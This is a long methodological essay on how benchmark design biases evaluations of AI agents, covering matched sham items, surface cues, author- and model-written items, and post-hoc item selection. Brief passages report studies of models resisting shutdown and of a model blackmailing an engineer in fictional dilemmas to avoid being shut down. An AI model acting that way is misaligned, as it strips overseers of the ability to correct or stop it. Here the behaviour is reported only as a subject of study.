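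To check whether the inserted sentence was conspicuous, they also removed the standard title and the repeated question wording from the documents and reran Llama-3.1-8B. The true document still won by 63.0% to 38.5%. The result applies most directly to questions with short answers, because their method of building the documents favoured these.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matches whole conversation histories, which is closer to the permission example. It tests whether a personal assistant distinguishes arrangements its user accepted from ones the assistant only proposed. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations automatically whenever the user's calendar is free. The user either agrees or changes the subject, asking how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks.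 The assistant should accept directly if the user agreed to the offer, and ask first if the user changed the subject.

Each of the 160 scenarios has five versions. In four of them, the assistant makes the proposal and the user accepts it, ignores it, accepts it and later revises it, or accepts it only for certain situations. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. Chen and colleagues assigned 16 scenarios to each of ten invented users and wrote five histories per user. Each scenario appears in every one of that user's histories, in a different version each time. This arrangement, called a Latin square, produces 50 histories and 800 test instances.

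The rotation puts the same 160 scenarios in every condition. This is a form of counterbalancing, which means spreading unwanted differences evenly across the conditions. Without it, the accepted proposals might happen to concern easy matters such as invitations, and the ignored ones difficult matters such as refunds. The five versions of each scenario are still not independent tests.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts after the proposal is accepted and asks after it is ignored. Even with the full conversation available, the four models did both in only 3% to 14% of pairs. Qwen3.8-Flash carried out the arrangement 44 percentage points more often after an ignored proposal than in the version where the assistant made no proposal, so mentioning an arrangement was enough to make the agent more likely to act on it.

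To keep the replies natural, Chen and colleagues had a model reword them, and kept a rewording only if three separate classifications agreed on what it did. They also banned words such as "okay" and "also" from replies that ignore a proposal, because these words can suggest agreement. This makes the correct answers clearer, but an agent could still do well by merely looking for words of agreement after each proposal.

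### Checks for length, wording and position cues

Shortcuts like this are surface cues, features of an item that predict the correct answer without being the reason for it. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found one in a benchmark for judging whether a photographed situation makes a request unsafe. The unsafe photographs were generally larger, so a rule that classified a picture as unsafe if either side was longer than 640 pixels was right in 82.3% of cases. That matched or beat six of the seven commercial models tested. On a corrected set of pictures, the rule did no better than chance.

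Authors can look for such cues by training a simple classifier on part of the input, such as the number of words or the position of a notice, and testing it on scenario families left out of its training data. In the permission benchmark with three versions, a classifier that always predicts "delete" is right two-thirds of the time. If a classifier trained only on word counts reaches 90%, the items need rewriting.

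Finding a cue doesn't prove that models use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied benchmarks that ask a model to find the step where an agent's run went wrong. In one set, each run contained a deliberately inserted error, and the agent's written reasoning stopped right after it. Picking the last step with any reasoning found 99.7% of the errors. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps while leaving the error in place. Models with no training on the benchmark lost at most 9 percentage points, but models trained on its answers lost 31 to 99. The cue therefore explained much of the trained models' success but little of the untrained models' scores.

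Length is the easiest cue to measure. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that in its dataset of replies ranging from cold to warm, the replies at one end of the scale were longer than those at the other in 79.5% of families. Length can also affect performance directly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models did worse on longer inputs even when the added material was only blank space. The target and sham versions should therefore be equally long, but the type of padding also matters. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model's score on a knowledge test fell from 59.1% to 57.5% when padded with neutral text, and to 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. The permission team should therefore pad its mailboxes with ordinary messages rather than blank space.

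Wording is harder to control, because any edit changes some words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical questions and found that the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the gender result does not by itself show bias. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text.

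Another solution is to reuse the same words. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a placebo prompt that keeps the original's format and total length but shuffles which description belongs to which entry. The permission team could likewise swap withdrawal notices between items, so that a notice about the Orion folder appears in an item about the Vega folder. Each notice would serve as the target in one item and the sham in another, so an agent could not infer the answer from the notice's length or vocabulary. An agent that stops whenever it sees the word "withdraw" would fail the sham items.

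An instruction's position can affect how a model responds, even when the wording is identical. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. In the permission benchmark, if the withdrawal is always the newest message, an agent that reads only the newest message will pass. The team should place both withdrawals and sham notices early, in the middle and late in the mailbox, and report results separately for each position.

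## When the same authors write the method, the items and the answers

Matched versions of each item can expose a module that blocks every deletion. But the permission team still has its own module in mind when it decides which kinds of lapse to include, how the managers phrase their messages, what the agent should have done and how well to set up the rival agents.

### How a shared blueprint favours a method

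The simplest advantage is that the 120 items cover only the two kinds of lapse the permission module handles, a later message from the manager and a date that has passed. But permission can also lapse because the manager moves to another department, or because it depended on the project staying closed and the project has reopened. Suppose an outsider adds 60 items of these kinds, and both the plain agent and the agent with the module wrongly delete the folder in 70% of them (the numbers are invented). Over all 180 items, the plain agent deletes wrongly in 108 (60%) and the agent with the module in 48 (27%), so the module's advantage falls from 50 percentage points to 33. Separate figures for the two sets are more informative, because they show that the module reduces wrong deletions by 50 points on the original items but doesn't reduce them on the new ones.

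The wording of the items can also help the module. The team collected phrases that signal a withdrawal, such as "no longer" and "on second thoughts", for the module to search for. If the same people write the managers' messages, they are likely to use those phrases, whereas a real manager might write only that the legal department wants to look through the old files first. Such a cue is harder to spot than a difference in length because it may help only the module. To test for it, the team can ask someone who hasn't seen the phrase list to write new messages, each from a one-line description of what it should convey. If the module's advantage shrinks, part of it came from the wording.

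A less obvious problem arises when a team writes the answer key using the method's definition of success. Suppose the manager writes, "Please delete the Orion folder by Friday", and the agent gets to it on Monday. The team thinks the permission expired on Friday, so it built the module to block the deletion and wrote an answer key that requires the folder to still exist. Someone else could read Friday as a deadline, in which case deleting the folder on Monday is late but correct. The plain agent's 90% failure rate on date items might then come largely from a different reading of the instruction. More runs would not reveal this, because the module and the answer key are both based on the team's reading.

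Finally, the team may give its rivals a weaker set-up. It has probably adjusted the module's instructions many times, while the plain agent runs with its original ones. A fairer comparison would give the plain agent one extra sentence telling it to check for newer messages before deleting anything, and as many tool calls as the module uses. If that sentence alone cut wrongful deletions from 55% to 10%, the module would account for only the last 5 points of the 50-point drop.

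The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to tune each rival with at least as much care and computing power as the new method, and to state how much tuning each one received. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), which compares ways of choosing which of an agent's self-written notes to keep, gives an example of such a statement. Every method with limited space chooses from the same notes and fills the same amount of space. Most rivals run at their default settings, but two are tuned on the evaluation tasks. This gives those two an unfair advantage, so if a new method still beats them, the reason can't be that they were tuned too little.

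### Evidence from human authors

An experiment at Yale University in 2012 tested whether people write materials that favour the result they expect. Nineteen undergraduates each designed a small study of how people talk about groups. Some of their sentences said that a group had thoughts or intentions, and others said that it had feelings. The researchers gave each student one of two opposite hypotheses about which kind people would find more natural, and 240 people then rated the sentences online. The students had no contact with the raters, so they could influence the ratings only through what they wrote.

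All ten students with one hypothesis got the result they expected, but only four of the nine with the other hypothesis did. Fifteen of the 19 studies pointed the same way, and the four exceptions all came from students who expected the opposite. If the hypotheses had made no difference, all four would have come from that group about 3% of the time. The most likely explanation is that people find one kind of sentence more natural, but that expectations led some students to write test sentences that gave the opposite result.

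Authors can also get very different results without favouring any of them. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) asked 15 research teams to design studies of five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious attitudes, with up to 13 teams working on each question. The teams didn't know the original researchers' methods or findings. Landy and colleagues then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the different studies, so differences between the groups couldn't explain the different results.

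For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the question on which the teams agreed most closely, the estimates ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. Each original hypothesis had the support of one unpublished study, but when Landy and colleagues combined all the teams' results, they found overall support for only two of the five.

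They also describe how a theory can affect the choice of materials. Researchers who believe that moral judgements are intuitive tend to write short, emotional scenarios, while those who believe that people reason their way to moral judgements tend to write complicated scenarios in which values conflict. Each group gives participants problems on which its own theory is likely to do well.

The closest parallel to agent research comes from biology. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) studied software that prepares raw data from chips that measure chemical marks on DNA. They found 19 pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in later work by people who had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced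 it and 64.3% of the later comparisons, where ties counted as half a win.

Two equally good methods would each win half the time, so the newer methods were better on average. But about two-thirds of their apparent lead over an even split disappeared when other people did the comparing. Buchka and colleagues suggest several reasons. Authors who get a bad result from their own method look for a bug, but they may accept a bad result from a competitor's. They also know how to set up their own method better than a competitor's, may report only its best variant, and test it on kinds of data they know well. Leaving out unfavourable results after seeing them would further increase the apparent lead.

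The survey's results could be biased, because the person who extracted them knew which papers had introduced the winning methods and had to judge some unclear graphs. The survey also counted wins without measuring how large they were, and its comparisons overlapped too much for ordinary significance tests.

An earlier survey, *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013), found a similar pattern in software for classifying data. All 43 of the surveyed papers that introduced a new method and tested it on real data described that method as better than its competitors or at least comparable. But five of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods named no clear winner. Boulesteix and colleagues conclude that the comparison in a paper introducing a method illustrates that the method works, and that users need separate, neutral studies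 to choose between methods. They add that many journals give such studies little consideration.

### What carries over to agent benchmarks

The Yale students influenced their results through written materials alone, and someone who writes an agent benchmark could do the same. The experiment with 15 teams shows that a benchmark by a single team can mislead even if the team has no favourite. The reasons Buchka and colleagues give for the success of new methods apply almost word for word to a team that compares its own agent with other people's.

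The sizes of these effects don't carry over to agent benchmarks. The Yale and crowdsourcing experiments measured how people respond to sentences and scenarios, and language models may be more or less sensitive to the same changes. Checking whether a folder still exists also leaves less room for interpretation than rating how natural a sentence sounds. However, researchers who build an agent benchmark often write the test cases and the correct answers as well as the method, so they have more ways to favour the method than someone who only chooses among existing datasets. The bias in agent research could therefore be larger than in the DNA software, but none of these studies measured it.

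Agent researchers could fairly easily measure directly how much their results depend on who wrote the test. Landy and colleagues needed thousands of participants because each person saw only one version of a study, but a team can run the same agent on items written by ten different groups in an afternoon.

### When a model writes the items

Many authors now have a language model write their items, which may reduce the influence of their own biases but introduces the model's. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English. Each model ranked itself first on average when it had both written the texts and graded the translations.

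To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it, Xu and colleagues also had an independent scoring program grade the translations. With that program grading, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places better on its own texts than on texts by the other two. When the model also did the grading, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, so both writing and grading contributed.

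One of their comparisons closely resembles the coverage problem. A model wrote either a Bemba text alone or the text together with an English translation to serve as the reference. When Gemini wrote both, it could translate its texts much better, and its error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Xu and colleagues infer that a model avoids writing what it can't translate. A team that writes each test case with its module's response in mind may likewise avoid cases the module can't handle.

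Telling the models to vary their topics and styles did not remove the advantage. Each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even across different topics. Selecting a more varied subset only partly reduced the advantage. The advantage may be smaller in English, where models write more varied text, but Xu and colleagues also found it with open-ended chat questions.

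*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) went further in separating the causes. It had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then compared each model's scores on its own tests with its scores on established human-written tests. To adjust for difficulty, it divided each score by the seven models' average on the same test. These relative scores were higher on the models' own tests, on average by 0.103 in mathematics (about 10% of the average score) and by 0.058 in language understanding.

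They then changed one ingredient at a time. They gave human-written questions a model's answer key, had a model reword human-written questions, and combined a model's questions with wording and answers from a separate model that stood in for a human. The answer key mattered most:

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67% | 80% |
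| Choice of questions | 18% | 11% |
| Wording | 15% | 9% |

A model that makes a mistake when writing the answer key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, so its wrong answer matches the key and counts as correct. The permission benchmark has the same weakness if one model decides that "by Friday" sets an expiry date and then takes the test. The exact shares probably don't apply to agents, since these questions had a single short answer and Yuan and colleagues measured each ingredient separately. But they are a good reason to check the answer key before worrying about style.

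Some benchmarks show little or no such advantage. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) used models from four families to generate tests in which the task is to find the anomaly in a text. Models did about equally well on tests from their own family and from others, and the top scorer on each family's test came from another family.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, found a similar average advantage for agents that use tools on live servers. Several model families wrote the 750 tasks, and models scored on average only 0.5 percentage points higher on tasks from their own family. But some models had a much larger advantage. GLM-5.1, for example, solved 71.9% of the tasks from its own family and 46.4% of the rest. Some of that gap might arise because its family wrote easier tasks. Comparing other models' scores on the same tasks could test this.

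Kamiński and colleagues recalculated the whole ranking after excluding from each model's score the tasks written by its own model family. The order hardly changed, although GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third. This correction takes almost no extra work on any benchmark written by several models, provided there is a record of which model wrote each item.

The scoring may explain part of the difference between these findings. In DynamicMCPBench, a program checks whether an agent reproduced the effects of a run that had already worked. The models that wrote the tasks do not grade the agents, and a task can only require results that its recorded run produced. This makes the wrong answers that mattered most in Yuan and colleagues' experiments less likely.

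### Two agent benchmarks from a single process

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistants benefit from what they saved in earlier sessions. The authors first wrote rules for the tasks. Two coding agents, one running GPT-5.4 and the other Claude Opus 4.6, then used the rules to generate 204 test sessions in 26 families and, in the same process, the prompts, graders and expected results. Three authors ran and checked the tasks, with at least one checking each family.

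The benchmark has good internal controls. Each agent does the same task with and without access to what it saved, and some sessions contain outdated or irrelevant information to catch shortcuts. These comparisons support the claim that saved experience helped the agents on these tasks, but they don't show whether assistants would benefit as much from the experience of real users. Xue and colleagues call for scenarios written by people or drawn from real interactions.

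They then used the benchmark to improve an agent framework called Hermes. They read runs in which Hermes had gained little from its saved experience, sorted the failures into five categories and built a mechanism for each one. The resulting system, Hermes+, was therefore designed around the test used to evaluate it. On that test, it raised the average benefit of saved experience from 0.13 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With saved experience available, both systems scored 0.66 overall.

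The clearest improvement came on tasks in which a new fact replaces an old one, where the benefit doubled from 0.12 to 0.24. One of the five mechanisms overwrites the old fact when a session ends, so the result suggests that the repair worked for the failures that inspired it. However, the benefit also varied more between runs than before. Xue and colleagues fairly describe Hermes+ as a diagnostic aid. They also tried it with other language models, and it matched or improved on Hermes with three of five models in total. This tests whether the mechanisms suit other models, but not whether they work on tasks from another source.

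*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) relied even more heavily on a single model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 1,342 items and their correct answers, and no human checked a sample of them. Most items are questions about what an agent should do next in a given situation, such as act, ask or refuse, or about what went wrong in a recorded run.

On the recorded runs, eight models agreed with the answer key in 69% to 95% of cases when the prompt listed the nine possible categories. When they had to describe the problem in their own words, agreement fell to between 54% and 62%, a drop of at least 14 percentage points for every model. Part of the high score therefore came from seeing the authors' categories. The exact drop is uncertain because Mazaheri and Mazaheri matched the free descriptions to categories automatically and had not validated that step.

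Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest on both the next-action items and the recorded runs. It may be the best of the eight models at these tasks, or it may share judgements with the larger Claude model that wrote the answer key. Nobody can tell which without labels from another source. Mazaheri and Mazaheri list most of these problems and warn against using the results to rank models. The items are adequate for their purpose, which was to show that the form of the prompt changes the scores.

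### Training on cases like the test

A blueprint can also reach the system under test through its training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced its misbehaviour rate on three such tests from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

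The training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this approach risky, because a developer who relied on the dilemmas would see misbehaviour almost disappear on them while much of it remained elsewhere.

In another set of training examples, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical problem, and the assistant gave advice. This set had about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas, but training on it produced about the same improvement on the original tests and the best results on the audits. The improvement is more convincing here because the training examples did not resemble the dilemmas in the tests.

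The permission team should expect a similar problem if it trained an agent on thousands of mailboxes generated from its list. Holding back the 120 test items from training would not help much, because they would have new names, folders and dates but the same kinds of lapse. The team would need at least one set of items whose authors had seen neither the list nor the training data.

### Comparing the remedies

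No single remedy deals with every kind of advantage.

| Remedy | What it can correct or reveal | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Outside item writers | Gaps in coverage and familiar wording; a biased answer key, if they also write the answers | Weak rivals, and the habits of the new writers |
| Several independent teams | The same problems, and how far the result depends on the writer | Weak rivals |
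| Another model family | Familiar wording, and mistakes that a model shares with its own answer key | The authors' list, if it is in the prompt |
| Items the method should not help with | Extra tuning and other general advantages | Gaps in coverage |
| Exchanging benchmarks with a rival's authors | Gaps in coverage, familiar wording and a biased answer key | Anything that both teams overlook |

Outside writers help only if they work from the construct and not from the authors' list. The permission team could show them the mailbox, the shared drive and the deletion tool, and ask for situations in which an agent should no longer use a permission it once had, as well as situations in which it still may. The team should not mention the module or say which result it hopes for, just as the 15 teams in Landy and colleagues' experiment did not know the direction of the original findings. Two people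 should independently decide the correct action for each item. If they disagree about "by Friday", the team can clarify the message or drop that item before testing any agent.

Several outside teams are better than one, because a single team can also be unrepresentative. Suppose four teams write items and the module reduces wrongful deletions by 45, 30, 5 and −2 percentage points (again invented numbers). The average reduction is 19.5 points, but the module did almost nothing on two teams' items, which matters more than the average. The researchers should report all four numbers and find out how those two teams' items differ from the others.

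Using another model family is much cheaper, but authors easily overestimate how much independence it adds. If the permission team pastes its list of lapses into the prompt, ten different models will all produce versions of the same blueprint. Xue and colleagues' two coding agents likewise worked from one set of rules. The benefit is greater if the models also propose the topics and check one another's answers. Yuan and colleagues had their models pool topics, reword one another's questions and revise their answers after seeing the others' attempts, and gave less weight to tests that disagreed with the combined result. The average correlation between the results and those on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

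Items that the method should not help with can be used to check whether the two agents differ in anything besides the method. The permission module, for example, should not make an agent better at finding a free meeting room. If the agent with the module completes 80% of such tasks and the plain agent only 60%, something else must differ between them, such as clearer general instructions or a higher limit on the number of steps. The team should then correct the set-up and repeat the main comparison. The team can easily borrow such tasks from an existing benchmark instead of writing them.

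Exchanging benchmarks suits two groups with competing methods. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) describes such an exchange for two data analysis methods. The researchers first reproduced each method's original evaluation, then tested each method on the study design used to evaluate the other. Using these existing designs instead of writing a new test limited their own influence on the comparison. The obvious partner for the permission team would be the developers of the rival agent, who have presumably written their own tests.

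### Do the authors know best?

Authors can reply that outsiders don't understand the mechanism well enough to test it. Some items do require expert knowledge to write. The pairs of histories in *ResidualAuth*, for example, differ only in who granted a second permission, and a casual writer would be unlikely to think of them. Outsiders may also write items that are ambiguous, too easy or don't test the mechanism, and a null result on such items would be weak evidence about the method.

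Landy and colleagues' results weaken this reply somewhat. The skill of the research teams explained almost none of the variation between their results, so the surprising results did not simply come from incompetent teams. But all of these teams were professional researchers, and writing a moral scenario may take less specialist knowledge than constructing a chain of permissions, so the finding does not show that anyone can write a good test of any mechanism.

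Authors can reasonably write the items that test whether their mechanism works as they think it does. But a claim that the method helps with a problem in general also covers cases they did not foresee, which they are the least able to supply. The permission team can therefore keep its 120 items, add a set written by outsiders and report the two results separately. If the module helps on the team's items but not on the outsiders' items, the team has shown that the mechanism works for the lapses on its list and that the list is too short.

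Authors can still help with the outsiders' set by explaining the environment, answering questions about what the tools do, and objecting to items that are impossible or unclear. They should make these objections in writing before any system has run, and publish the rejected items with the reasons. Otherwise they could use objections to remove every case that their method would fail.

Reviewers could also run a quick check adapted from Landy and colleagues' project, which asked other scientists to predict the result of each version of a study from its materials. The predictions correlated with the actual results, even among versions that tested the same hypothesis. A reviewer could similarly read 20 of the permission items and a description of the module, then predict which items the module will pass. If the reviewer can do this mainly by matching each item to an entry in the module's list,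 the benchmark tests little beyond that list.

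## Revising and selecting items after seeing results

Even careful authors make mistakes in their items, and many of these are found only when an agent runs on them. The permission team might discover that an agent deleted the wrong folder because two folders had the same name. The team should fix the item, but by then it also knows which agent failed. Outcome-aware construction means writing, revising, keeping or dropping items while knowing how the tested systems did on them. It can make two equally good agents score differently, even if the team can defend every change.

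### Broken items and inconvenient ones

An item is broken if someone can show the fault without knowing how any agent did on it. For example, the manager's message may name a folder that isn't on the drive, or the withdrawal may arrive only after the agent has finished. An item is inconvenient if it is sound but gives a result the team did not want.

Removing flawed items and selecting items that favor a result look alike to the team, because teams mostly inspect items with surprising results, and ordinary language can nearly always be read in more than one way. Suppose the team's own agent fails an item that a rival solves. The team rereads the manager's message in the item, notices that "hold off for now" could mean an hour or a month, and drops the item as ambiguous. The phrase is ambiguous, but other items may contain it too, and the team has no reason to reread the ones its agent passed.

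Dropping items after seeing the results can create a gap between two equally good agents. In a new invented case, two such agents each take the 120 items once. Both solve 30 items, neither solves another 30, only the first solves a further 30, and only the second solves the remaining 30, so each solves 60. The team, which built the first agent, rereads the 30 items that only the second agent solved and drops 15 of them as ambiguous. The first agent has now solved 60 of 105 items (57.1%) and the second 45 of 105 (42.9%), a gap of 14.3 percentage points. If the items were independent, two equally good agents would differ by at least this much only about 4% of the time, so the team could report a statistically significant improvement.

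Now suppose that half the items in each of the four groups are equally ambiguous. If the team applied its standard to all 120 items, it would drop 15 from every group and keep 60. Each agent solved 30 of those 60, so the gap would disappear. The standard was reasonable, and a reviewer who checked the 15 items the team actually dropped would agree with every decision. The bias arose because the team applied the standard only where its own agent had lost.

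### Fresh runs and fresh items

Running both agents again on the 105 remaining items may expose the false gap, depending on why they solved different items the first time.

If each agent has an even chance of solving every item, the second agent was lucky on the 15 dropped items, and on a new run both agents will on average solve half of the remaining items. But the second agent may reliably understand forwarded messages, while the first agent reliably understands dates, and the dropped items may all have contained forwarded messages. In that case, the same items will produce the same results every time the team runs them.

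Most real cases probably lie in between. In the "partly stable" row below, the first agent solves the dropped items 20% of the time and the second solves them 80% of the time, but each still solves an average of 60 of the original 120 items.

| Items and runs (invented numbers) | First agent | Second agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 items, original runs | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 105 kept items, original runs | 60 | 45 | 14.3 |
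| 105 kept items, fresh runs, pure chance | 52.5 | 52.5 | 0 |
| 105 kept items, fresh runs, partly stable | 57 | 48 | 8.6 |
| 105 kept items, fresh runs, fully stable | 60 | 45 | 14.3 |
| 120 fresh items | 60 | 60 | 0 |

To find out which row applies, the team can rerun both agents several times on the original 120 items, including the dropped ones. If the second agent keeps solving the dropped items and the first keeps failing them, the difference is stable, and only fresh items can remove the bias.

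The fresh items must come from the same process that produced the original 120, before any were dropped. If the authors now avoid forwarded messages because these "cause ambiguity", the new items will favour the first agent just as the old selection did.

### Adversarial filtering

Some builders deliberately select items by outcome. When language models began to match human scores on standard tests, researchers made the tests harder by removing questions that were easy for a chosen model, a method called adversarial filtering. An extreme version in the invented case would keep only the 60 items that the first agent failed. The first agent would then score 0%, and the equally good second agent would score 50%.

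*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect with 18 language models. Its filter, AFLite, uses a chosen model to convert each question into numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a training set. If enough of the classifiers answer a test question correctly, the filter removes it, and the process repeats with the remaining questions. Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with each of the 18 models, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 on the questions that remained.

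Filtering with stronger models left questions that were harder for almost every model. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

However, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Models that shared a base with the filter model were hurt most. Apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall, these models dropped several places, and none rose. Some of the changes in ranking were probably due to chance, because on two datasets the strongest filters left all the scores within about ten points of each other, where a few answers can change the order. But chance would not lower the models that shared the filter's base so consistently.

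Filtering also favoured questions with disputed answers. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each question, and the stronger the filter model, the less they agreed about the questions it left in. The comparison between models therefore depended on the most debatable answers. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filter models might spread the disadvantage more fairly, but the remaining questions would still be the more disputed ones, as they were with every filter.

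Tests whose questions people had written to fool a particular model also showed signs of the same bias. In two rounds of one such dataset, most models scored about as well as guessing, while the targeted model did markedly worse. There is less evidence here, because only two of the 18 models had been targets.

All these models were small by current standards and answered fixed questions, so the size of the effects may not carry over to agents. Their direction probably will, since selecting items that one system fails must lower that system's score on the original runs. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the model that filtered the items to measure how hard the new test is.

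### The winner's curse

Selection can also inflate a score when the items stay the same. If a team tries ten versions of its agent and reports the best, the winner is probably both good and lucky, so its score overstates how well it will do next time. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose ten versions each have a 50% chance of passing any item, and their results are independent. The best of them will score about 57% on 120 items, although all ten are equally good.

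Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for automatic prompt tuning, in which a program tries many instructions for a model and keeps the best ones. Their method, SIREN, starts when the search is over and the shortlist of prompts can no longer change. It takes questions that the search did not use and splits them into two halves at random. The first half determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the second half supplies the scores. If prompt *k* scores *S*ₖ on the first half and *T*ₖ on the second, the result of the split is

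Σₖ *w*ₖ*T*ₖ, where *w*ₖ = exp(*S*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ).

SIREN averages this result over ten splits. Within a split, it never uses the same question both to choose a prompt and to score it, so a lucky answer in the first half cannot also raise the score. To estimate the uncertainty, SIREN randomly reweights the questions 2,000 times, which takes much less compute than repeating the search.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on mathematics and law questions with 11 models, two search methods and four search budgets, 176 combinations in all. The best prompt's score, which is what is usually reported, averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a common reference, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference. In 67 of the 176 combinations, the best prompt's score led to a different conclusion from the reference about whether tuning had improved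 on the default prompt. SIREN did so in nine.

These figures make the winner's curse look larger than it was. The common reference is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule, which is close to a plain average of the prompts. If two prompts score 40% and 30%, the better one gets a weight of only 52.5%. The best prompt should beat such an average even without luck. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with how the rule it was meant to describe performed on fresh data. The average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the best-prompt score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from the choice of what to report rather than from luck.

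A developer who plans to deploy one prompt can choose it on one set of items and report its score on another. Using separate sets matters more after a long search, because the best score in Zhang and colleagues' simulations became more inflated as the number of candidates grew. SIREN does not correct for dropped items, because it treats the set of questions as fixed.

### Four approaches from 2026

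Recent systems often use models' failures to write new items instead of deleting easy ones. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, a group of AI agents that turns existing datasets into new tests. After a model takes the first version, one agent studies the model's wrong answers. It checks that the answer key was right, compares the errors with correct answers to similar questions, and writes advice for making harder items. Other agents then write a new set from the original material.

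The team used this step for 14 of its 16 benchmarks. The errors came from Qwen3.8-27B for questions about images and from Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash for questions with audio, and both models also appear in the published results. This could put them at a disadvantage, as in adversarial filtering. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash still came first among the five models tested on the audio benchmarks, though its lead might otherwise have been larger. The researchers compared the quality of items with and without the refinement step, but not the rankings of the models. Testing every model on both versions would show whether refinement lowers the two Qwen models' scores more than the other models' scores.

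*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate office tasks, such as scheduling meetings, then ran three agents on them. At least two people read each task with the agents' runs and judged whether the task and its expected solution made sense. The researchers kept only tasks that both approved. They used the reasons for rejection to improve the instructions for generating tasks, and went through this cycle three times to reach 580 tasks.

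Changing the instructions that generate tasks is better than patching single tasks, because it also improves tasks that nobody complained about. But two of the three observed agents ran on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, which were later among the six models scored. If either model found a sensible solution missing from the answer key, the reviewers could notice and correct the key, but a sensible solution that only DeepSeek-V3.2 would find would still count as a failure. Naik and colleagues also excluded tasks with several equally good solutions, which makes scoring more consistent but limits the conclusions to tasks with one right solution.

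*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by cause before repairing anything. The system generates office tasks for training agents and gives each task about 42 scoring criteria. After an agent attempts a task, a model judges whether each criterion the agent did not fully meet failed because of the agent, the task or the criterion itself. The system repairs faults in tasks and criteria but changes nothing when the agent was at fault. The first versions had on average 1.66 faulty criteria per task and another 0.92 that failed because of the task. Both figures fell to zero after three rounds.

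The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the system accepts a task only when it finds no more such faults and discards tasks that keep failing. The system also never examines the criteria that the agent met, so a criterion that is too lenient, or wrong in a way that favours the agent, stays in the task. GLM-5.2 both attempts the tasks and sorts the failures, so it may mark a criterion as faulty when it has misunderstood it. This is tolerable in training data, but in a test these repairs would favour GLM-5.2 over other models. A team that uses the method to build a test should check a sample of the successes as carefully as the failures.

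The strictest rules come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopArena*, a benchmark of how well one model directs a separate coding agent. In 160 of its questions, the model reads a progress report and picks the best of four possible next instructions. The researchers fixed the four instructions, their order and the test conditions before seeing any results. To find the right answer, they then ran each instruction twice from the same saved state. They kept a question only if the same instruction won both times, and they never rewrote a rejected question to save it. Later reviews of clarity could not change an answer or remove a question.

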